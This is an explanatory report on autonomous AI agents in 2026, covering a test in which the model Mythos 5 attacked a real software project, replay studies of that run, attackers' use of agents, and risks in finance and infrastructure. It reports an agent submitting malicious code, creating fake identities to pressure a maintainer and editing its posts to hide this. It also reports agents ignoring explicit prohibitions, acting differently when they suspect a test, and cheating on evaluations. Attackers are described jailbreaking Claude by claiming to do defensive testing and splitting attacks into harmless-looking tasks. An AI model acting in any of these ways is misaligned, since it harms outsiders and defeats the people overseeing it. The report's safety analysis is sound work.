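In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task in the expected way and then wrongly concluded that an unrelated public software project was part of the network it was supposed to attack, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). The agent submitted malicious code to the project and created fake identities to pressure its volunteer maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its first security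 alert, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

In a number of runs, a mistake in the set-up made the task harder than AISI intended and led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its instructions. But that cannot be the whole cause, because agents also overstepped in other runs when they had everything they needed.

#### What happened when researchers replayed it

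Mythos 5's reasoning often included the claim that the maintainer was part of the simulation, and the obvious defence of its behaviour is that it believed this. AISI and Anthropic each tested this explanation by returning the model to a point in the original run, changing the notes it had to work from and letting it continue. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports AISI's results. These replays were simulated, so nothing the model did could reach a real person.

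| Replay | Change to the model's notes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in Infobae, before the attack | None | Started the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic, in Infobae, before the attack | Warning that real people could be harmed | Started it in 13% |
| Anthropic, in Infobae, attack under way | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Anthropic, in Infobae, attack under way | Evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
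| Järviniemi and colleagues, about to submit the code | 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected with the test | Attacked every time |
| Järviniemi and colleagues, about to submit the code | The same, plus a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Attacked in 3 of 25 replays |

Timing probably explains much of why a warning worked well for Anthropic but evidence had no effect for AISI. AISI resumed the run when the model had already settled on its plan and was about to submit the code. Anthropic describes a kind of "momentum", in which the model treats its approach as already justified because of its own progress notes.

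The last row of the table is worrying because agents still violated an explicit prohibition in 12% of replays. It also suggests that a direct order may work much better than giving the model facts and leaving it to infer that it should stop. A person giving an agent a long task should therefore state the limits at the start, because the agent may not notice them later.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked Mythos 5 directly whether attacking would be harmful. After about four additions to its notes, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When they let it continue the task with the same notes, it attacked anyway. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though for some the gap depended on how the researchers worded the question.

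The model's mistakes also all favoured carrying on. It often argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the model had merely been confused, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning". It falls between misunderstanding the rules and knowingly breaking them, because the model reached a false belief that permitted what it was already doing.

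According to Infobae, Anthropic called the use of fake identities a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its own tests. It also concluded that Mythos 5 had no goals of its own and was trying to finish the assigned task throughout. This is somewhat reassuring for people who fear that AI systems will develop hidden plans, but the maintainer would have faced the same attack either way. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, three other models started the attack in 0% to 13% of Anthropic's replays, so capable models do not inevitably behave this way.

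### Do these cases tell us about ordinary use?

The break-in at Hugging Face and the attack on the software project may have resulted largely from unusual conditions. Both began in tests where someone had asked an agent to hack something and switched off the filters that discourage hacking. Some of the tasks were impossible, and the main model at OpenAI was not commercially available. AISI accepts that its own design choices and settings enabled the behaviour to some degree.

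Good evidence supports this view. After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model would compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for sabotage by four models working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed cases.

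After finding that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems, Anthropic also scanned about 481 million of its own records from testing, training and other internal work. The scan, described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found four such incidents and nothing else as severe. All four came from cybersecurity tests by one outside partner, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation but a set-up mistake had connected it to the internet. This is reassuring, but only 9.2 million of the records showed enough sign of internet access for a closer look, and an agent without a connection cannot attack an outsider. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four incidents.

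Others regard the incidents as warnings. OpenAI uses the phrase "warning shot", as does Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She adds that it may be the last one people get. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Google, Meta and China's Moonshot AI also disclosed cases of undesired behaviour by agents during 2026, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

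The strongest reason to take the warnings seriously is that several of the contributing conditions also occur when companies use agents. Companies give agents long tasks, some of which turn out to be impossible, and often leave them unsupervised. AISI (2026) cites long tasks as a reason its findings matter beyond testing. Companies also increasingly let several agents work together, and Hugging Face showed how readily agents can adopt each other's goals.

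OpenAI's hundredfold reduction applies to ChatGPT's set-up. A firm that builds its own agent on the same model may have different instructions and fewer controls, so it may not see the same reduction. Even a large reduction can leave many failures when use is heavy. If safeguards cut the failure rate from one run in a thousand to one in 100,000, ten million runs would still produce 100 failures.

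Newer models may be safer, but it is hard to be sure. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack in AISI's replays of the incident, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this is partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the replays because it was too aware of being in a simulation. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave differently in real use. Replays could also overstate the danger, since a model that attacks because it thinks nothing is real might behave better once it knows that real people are involved, but Mythos 5's replays make this hard to rely on.

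The July incidents therefore probably exaggerate the chance that an office agent will hack another company, since ordinary products have filters against hacking and ordinary tasks seldom call for it. They are more relevant to less dramatic overreach that a filter for cyberattacks isn't designed to stop, such as deleting a database the agent has permission to edit or taking a stranger off a gym's waiting list. If the joinery owner tells her agent to settle every bill by Friday, and one has no matching purchase order, she has given it an impossible task. She would be wise to tell it in advance that leaving such a bill unpaid and asking her about it counts as finishing the job.

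## How do attackers and defenders use autonomous agents?

Some attackers run their own agents and tell them to break into other people's systems. The methods are mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords, deceptive emails and flaws in outdated software, but agents make them much cheaper to use.

### What autonomy changes for an attacker

In a break-in, an attacker looks for exposed systems, finds a way into one, explores the network behind it and copies anything valuable. A person has to read the results of each step before starting the next. An agent can read them in seconds, and an attacker can run many agents at once. A joinery firm that never justified an afternoon of a skilled criminal's work may be worth attacking if an agent needs only ten minutes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026,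 also concludes that lower costs make marginal targets worth attacking.

People disagree about how much skill an attacker still needs. In November 2026, the FBI warned that ARTEX, an open-source program that automates several stages of a break-in, lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026). Cisco Talos, a security research team, argues that AI systems still need skilful instruction and that a novice may struggle when a system goes wrong.

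A case in Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* partly supports both views. An agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek failed to break into its first target, then picked another and obtained attack code for it without help. The attacker took over by hand when the agent could not get past login barriers.

Anthropic found that people also kept making the decisions that mattered most to them. They chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from what they stole.

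### The 2025 espionage campaign

The main early example of attackers using autonomous agents is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The group told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

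Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The agent often overstated its findings, claimed to have passwords that did not work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

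The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* notes that some researchers question whether the campaign was as successful or as autonomous as Anthropic reported. Doubt is reasonable because Anthropic inferred the agent's share of the work from the speed and pattern of its requests, and could see only what passed through Claude. That share also doesn't measure how many of the decisions the agent made, since the 10% to 20% of the work left to humans included choosing whom to attack and what to take.

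### What changed in 2026

By 2026, criminals and lone individuals were working in much the same way as the state group. The table shows four of the operations Anthropic reported in September.

| Who | Reach | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group whose methods fit Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Sent deceptive emails and rebuilt malware whenever security products detected it | Made each targeting decision and refined the agents' instructions |
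| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 customers of one software provider | Nearly all the work in that theft | Set general goals and demanded payment |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched security products for unknown flaws around the clock | Worked hands-on only against victims in China |
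| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Scouted targets, reviewed code and extracted data | Ran the campaign alone |

The attacks were also fast. In one linked to ShinyHunters, the attackers went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The Russian group's agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and kept changing it until the products could not. This could cause defenders a longer-lasting problem, because security companies normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces them to build new ones. Anthropic says that, at least in theory, capable attackers could now get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

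Attackers also stole access to AI. The hacktivist ran for a month entirely on other people's keys, so the victims paid for the usage and the activity looked like theirs. In the worst such cases in 2026, fraudulent charges reached $1 million before anyone stopped them, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. The attackers also used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its strongest ones. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step, so more autonomous attacks are not necessarily more harmful.

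In September, Google's threat researchers reported that they had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). In November, they reported for the first time that attackers were finding and exploiting flaws without human involvement. On a server its operator had left exposed, they found a program that compares a web application's code before and after a security update, identifies the flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an attack. The server also held stolen data, though that doesn't prove the program stole it. A note in the settings labeled the program a pilot, so this may have been an early trial.

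Symantec found an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a decoy that never ran the attacker's tools, so the figure comes from the agent's design, not from observed actions.

### How capable the models are

AISI measures hacking ability partly by the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability, based on the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing slightly less than threefold per year. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded even the faster trend.

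AISI reported that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. A newer version became the first model to complete all of the institute's simulated network attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

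These results show what a model can do to a poorly guarded network. The simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also reported in its July summary that it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate a score if nobody catches it.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw and building an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit building. Its advantage in finding flaws was less clear, because earlier models were already good at that.

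### Why the open-weight delay matters

The best models for hacking are closed, so people can use them only through a service that the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models.

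In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that two earlier open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has since widened.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban accounts, as Anthropic did with the campaigns it reported. Nobody can do that with a downloaded copy, and users can often remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests. AISI therefore treats the delay before open models catch up as preparation time. Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar abilities without the safeguards. If the delay holds at six to seven months, attackers could have an open equivalent of an April model by about November. AISI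 warns, however, that open models may not follow the usual schedule in matching the jump that Mythos Preview made.

The gap on the hardest tasks can also be larger than the average delay suggests. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 could not run code of its choice in any of 41 exploit-building tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. But by late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

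Uren (2026) argues in Lawfare that progress in open models makes the debate over restricting Mythos moot. That seems too strong, because a half-year delay is useful to a company that can repair its software in weeks, though much less so to a joinery firm with an old router that will never get another update.

### What defenders' agents do

Defenders have had their clearest success in finding flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after an early version of Mythos Preview found them, according to AllMind AI's *The zero-days are numbered*. Epoch AI cites a claim by Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Anthropic partner, that the latest models did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Across 21 large organisations, disclosures of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

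Some of that rise probably came from spending, since Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work. The results were much more modest for curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, where Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched curl, which may be why so little was left to find.

Agents can also sort security alerts. A large company's software produces far more warnings than its staff can read, and most are harmless. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* describes a system that combines records from computers, accounts and networks, then gives analysts a short list of the incidents that matter. This could save a lot of time, but if the agent wrongly dismisses an attack, a person may never see it.

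Fixing flaws is harder to automate safely than finding them. Google uses one agent, Big Sleep, to find flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. But a fix protects users only after they install it, and a bad fix can break software that people depend on.

After the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to start agents on low-risk work and increase their autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". For example, a security team might let an agent rank alerts for several months and compare its rankings with analysts' choices. If the agent did well, the team could let it disconnect a suspicious laptop but still require approval before it wiped one.

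### How a defensive agent can do harm

A defensive agent must be able to lock accounts and disconnect computers, so its mistakes can disrupt the business it protects. Suppose the joinery firm buys a security service, and the service's agent detects the bookkeeping agent paying thirty suppliers within a minute. It wrongly flags the payments as theft and locks the accounts software, so the firm can't pay anyone else. In a large company, an agent could repeat the same mistake on thousands of computers before anyone noticed. An attacker might also trigger such an outage by making normal activity look suspicious.

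Prompt injection is also a risk because the agent reads computer logs, which often record whatever a visitor typed. The agent may have more access than any employee, which would make it a particularly valuable target for hijacking.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns about both dangers but doesn't cite a real case. It advises organisations to let defensive AI act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. It also advises them to test how their defences would work if the AI failed or an attacker took it over.

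### Does autonomy favour attack or defence?

Attackers benefit from the time that updates take. Publishing a fix also reveals the flaw, and an agent can turn that flaw into an attack while organisations are still testing the update. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that in August 2026, an attacker who probably used AI tools hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in the print software PaperCut, four days after the flaws were disclosed. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders. An attacking agent that fails against nine targets out of ten may still be profitable, but no company would keep a defensive agent that wrongly shut down one system in ten.

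Defenders have advantages too. They can use the strongest models months before open equivalents appear, and software makers can search their own code before releasing it. Mozilla hopes that, if serious flaws are limited in number, enough searching will remove most of them. Google also found that current attack programs "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, though it expects them to become stealthier. In Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says defenders must adopt agents or risk falling behind. His argument about speed is sound, although Google sells such defences.

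For now, autonomous agents probably help attackers more where updates are slow, as they are at many small firms, and help defenders more where a software maker searches its code thoroughly and updates users automatically. The evidence is too thin to say which effect is larger. Google counted at least 11 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that had no fix yet) a month in 2026, up from 8 a month in 2025, but investigators may just have become better at spotting them.

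Better evidence would come from comparing how soon attackers exploit a flaw after its fix is released with how soon most users install the fix. If exploitation keeps speeding up more than installation does, attackers are gaining. Repeated searches of the same software would show whether serious flaws are running out, as curl's results hint, or whether each new model finds more. The most direct test would compare break-ins at similar organisations with and without defensive agents, and count the outages those agents caused as well as the attacks they stopped.

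## What are the dangers in finance and critical infrastructure?

If the joinery firm's agent pays the wrong supplier, the firm loses one payment and the owner can call her bank. The same kind of mistake would do far more damage at a bank or a water company. An agent there could repeat it thousands of times before anyone checked, and other organisations might act on the result before it was corrected. A bank that receives money by mistake may pass it on within seconds, and a pump that has run dry may need replacing even if the operator corrects the mistake.

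Few firms let AI agents trade, make payments or run machinery unsupervised, so most warnings rely on older automated systems, simulations and reasoning about what could happen.

### What financial firms let agents do

The best survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Only 2%, or about two of the 105 firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

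Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of surveyed firms expected agents to approve outcomes for customers (presumably including loans), execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments. The survey describes only the firms that took part, and a share of firms can be a poor guide to a share of the market. Ten respondents ran 62% of the AI systems that firms rated as most important, so a policy change at one large bank could matter more than changes at dozens of small ones.

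Big trading firms are cautious too. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. This refers to newer forms of AI, since conventional programs have traded shares for decades without a person approving each order.

Hong Kong's securities regulator found that 30% of the firms it surveyed used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, with some use in trading-related work, according to HK01. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That 93% can be consistent with the British 2%, because an agent that sorts emails unprompted has some autonomy but not broad autonomy.

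### What regulators have warned about

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. A year later, the Bank told Parliament in its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that risks from advanced AI were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". The committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

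The main concern about trading is that agents responding in similar ways to the same triggers could make prices swing more violently in a crisis. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, raised this concern in *Agents of change* and suggested that markets might need a kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. She also said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic.

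According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, trading firms use the more autonomous kinds of AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. They are reluctant to use them for trading because they find it hard to predict what the models will do, or to set reliable limits on them when markets change quickly. The Bank expects this reluctance to weaken if AI starts to beat older trading models in tests.

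*Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, said in November that trading agents could collude. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which AI programs ended up manipulating prices without communicating, by responding to each other's trades. This would be difficult for regulators because there would be no messages to find. But Hall did not call for new rules, and pointed out that people have always had trouble controlling those who act for them.

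AI models are hard to use in payments because they can give different answers to the same request, while a payment system has to produce one clear and legally certain result. In mid-2026, shoppers and merchants mostly used agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves, according to Breeden. Technology companies and payment firms were working to automate that last step, and developers had already published more than 1,500 tool servers that could make payments. If an agent buys the wrong holiday, it is unclear how the customer should prove what she authorised, or who should bear the loss. In October, the FCA said it would work on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

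Lending gets less attention in these statements, perhaps because someone usually has time to review a loan. But if many lenders used the same model, they could all turn down the same applicants, or stop lending to the same industry in the same week. A business refused by one bank would then have nowhere else to borrow.

### Two failures that predate AI agents

#### The 2010 flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account in a joint report.

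At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, linked to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. Their trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster, even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

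The price of the futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, because many automated traders had stopped buying. Some shares traded at a cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The selling program followed its owner's instructions, and the damage came from how other programs responded, so the crash did not require any single program to malfunction. People still disagree about how much the selling program contributed. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them. US authorities said his trading had contributed to the crash.

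#### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, an ordinary software mistake cost Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained a function Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new software reused the setting that switched that function on.

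When the market opened, the old function kept sending orders because it could not detect when it had bought or sold enough. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Its staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made those servers run the old function too. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them.

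Knight could not quickly tell which part of its system was at fault, so human intervention made matters worse. Each minute of uncertainty cost about $10 million. This is a warning for firms that rely on staff to step in when an agent goes wrong, because those staff need to know what to stop.

### How many agents could act together

Correlated action means that many agents do the same thing at the same time because of something they share. Suppose 40 investment funds each have an agent that manages £5 million of the same company's bonds. The agents run on the same model and read the same news service. One morning, the service publishes an ambiguous report about the company's debts. All the agents interpret it as bad news and try to sell, but buyers want only £50 million of the bonds. The price falls sharply, the agents treat the fall as confirmation, and funds holding other bonds from the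 same industry start selling those too.

The danger is hard to detect by testing one agent. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of misreading a report like this, and buyers can absorb sales from at most ten agents. If the agents make mistakes independently, about two will sell on average, and the chance that more than ten will sell is about three in a million. If they all make the same mistake together, that chance is 5%. Each fund's own tests would show the same 5% error rate in both cases.

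Real agents would fall somewhere between these extremes. Two funds using the same model may still give it different instructions, data and limits, and a model's answers vary somewhat between runs. But shared suppliers are common. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest providers of AI models account for 54% of the provider relationships that British firms reported, and the three largest cloud and computing companies account for 79%. Only 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, according to 凤凰网.

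#### How language-model agents differ from older programs

The trading programs of 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules. A language-model agent can also read news and company reports, so it might detect an implausible price and stop selling. But it might also act on a false rumour or follow a malicious instruction hidden in a press release (prompt injection). Most agents are too slow to compete with high-frequency programs, since a model may take seconds to respond. For now, they seem more likely to be used to choose a fund's investments than to make thousands of trades a second.

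Knight's mistake directly affected only its own trading because the firm ran its own software. A faulty update to a widely used AI model could affect many firms on the same day, even if none of them had changed anything.

Experiments give some reason for optimism. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models in a simulated market based their trades more on an asset's underlying value than people do, and did not produce the large price bubbles that human traders do. Their strategies also varied less, which could make markets calmer on most days but make it more likely that many models will sell at once on a bad day. In other experiments, models mostly relied on their own information instead of following the crowd, but instructions to maximise profit could make them follow it.

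These are small artificial markets, and the models in them are now old. As of June, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, was still working on a more realistic test with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. *Project Logos* (2026) puts language-model agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market to find out what makes them act alike.

#### Could agents cause a bank run?

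AI agents could cause a bank run, though nobody has observed this. If many households let agents move their savings to whichever bank seems safest or pays the most interest, a false report about one bank could lead thousands of agents to withdraw money within minutes. The withdrawals themselves could then put the bank in danger.

Bank runs can already happen quickly. In March 2023, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. AI agents could remove the time people take to read the news and decide, and they could act at any hour. But households would first have to give agents control of their savings, which few seem to have done. Deposit insurance also gives most savers little reason to withdraw their money, and banks can delay unusual transfers. A run by companies' agents seems more plausible, because companies often hold far more than the insured amount.

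### Where AI controls equipment, and where it advises

Power stations, waterworks and factories run on operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The main official guidance on using AI in these systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries. It sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the machinery.

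| Part of the system | Typical use of AI | Does AI control equipment? |
|---|---|---|
| Local controllers for pumps, valves and similar devices | Small prediction models detect faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state | Sometimes, within narrow limits |
| Control room for one process | Models look for early signs of faults and alert operators | No, it advises |
| Systems for a whole site | Models predict when machines need maintenance and recommend actions | No, it advises |
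| Business offices | Language models and agents improve workflows and analyse data from the plant | No, though agents may act on office software |

The table lists typical and possible uses, so it doesn't show how many plants have adopted each one. It suggests that the AI closest to the machinery is usually a small prediction model, and that language-model agents are mostly used in the office. CISA and its partners say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for industrial equipment. They also advise operators to limit AI's active control unless a human is in the loop, and to send data out of the plant for analysis so that the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into the plant.

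AI does control equipment in some well-documented exceptions, but these involve specialised systems rather than language-model agents. Google announced in 2018 that AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres, after two years of only making recommendations to staff. The system chose new settings every five minutes, a separate local system checked them against safety limits, and operators could take back control at any time. In 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR reported that AI had run part of a chemical plant for 35 days.

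Mobile networks have long used software that adjusts radio settings and switches off equipment when traffic is low. A mistake by this software could cut off calls, but the operator can usually restore the old settings, so it is less likely to cause lasting harm than a mistake by automation in a chemical plant.

Health care uses some automated systems that act on patients directly and others that advise clinicians. Some insulin pumps adjust a patient's dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor, but they have one narrow task and fixed limits. American regulators approved the first of these pumps in 2016. AI that reads scans or drafts notes generally advises a clinician, though language models are starting to do more than advise. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic could renew some routine prescriptions, with doctors reviewing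 the early renewals. That system controls no equipment, but a wrong renewal could still harm a patient.

AI that only advises can also be dangerous. CISA and its partners warn that operators may miss a safety problem because the AI missed it, or lose the skills they need to run the plant by hand. False alarms can distract staff or lead them to shut down healthy equipment.

Plants may also acquire AI without deciding to, for example when a waterworks replaces a controller. Some suppliers now build AI into their devices, and the agencies expect future devices to modify how equipment is controlled. They advise buyers to insist on knowing where the AI is and being able to switch it off.

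Attackers can reach physical equipment without AI agents. Since October 2026, hackers have overheated refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets by logging in to controllers that were open to the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *Lessons on security from Microsoft, FAA, JPMorgan outages*. Some freezers reached 50°C. Most of these controllers no longer receive security updates. AI agents could make it easier to search for other controllers that are open to the internet.

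### What caused the November 2026 outages?

In November 2026, a run of failures at large organisations at first looked like the kind of linked breakdown that regulators fear. AI researcher Rohit Krishnan estimated that it was probably the worst series of technology outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). The dates below come from an Associated Press report carried by KSL, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

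| Date | What failed | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email | A server upgrade failed, partly because of a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | US air traffic network, grounding flights for over four hours | Overloaded old equipment |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase payments | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
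| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance and security patches |

The Associated Press reported no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft also ruled out AI and agents as the cause of its own failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Companies have an interest in how people explain their failures, so their statements are not conclusive. But their explanations differ in ways that are hard to attribute to a single hidden cause. Attacks did happen around the same time, including one on an unclassified CIA system, which made it easier to mistake the whole series of outages for an attack campaign.

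At least one of the outages, at the NSA, was indirectly linked to AI. AI had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had failed to restart properly after this patching, according to Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*. No AI agent took down the NSA's network. Patching may also have contributed to other outages, but Microsoft did not explain what its original network fix was for.

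The Bank of England warned in July that faster patching could itself cause disruption. But delay is also risky, because a published fix reveals the flaw. A bank that needs a week to test an update may have to choose between installing it early, which could break its payment system, and leaving that system open to attack until testing is finished.

The outages also showed how failures spread without AI. Hindustan Times reports that Microsoft's problems delayed trading firms, stopped companies from publishing their earnings and led one company to call off a bond sale. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank concluded financial firms should avoid depending on a single provider of critical software. The same advice applies to AI models, but a second provider helps only if the firm has tested switching to it. According to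 Lewis Silkin, only a minority of British financial firms had tested their plans for leaving a cloud provider.

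## What changes when autonomous machines act in the physical world?

A driverless taxi or an armed drone can hurt someone within a second of a mistake, and nobody can reverse the injury. Such machines also rely on sensors and radio links that outsiders can deceive or block. Public data is much better for taxis than for weapons, because taxi companies publish some figures and California's regulators require others.

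### How driverless taxis spread

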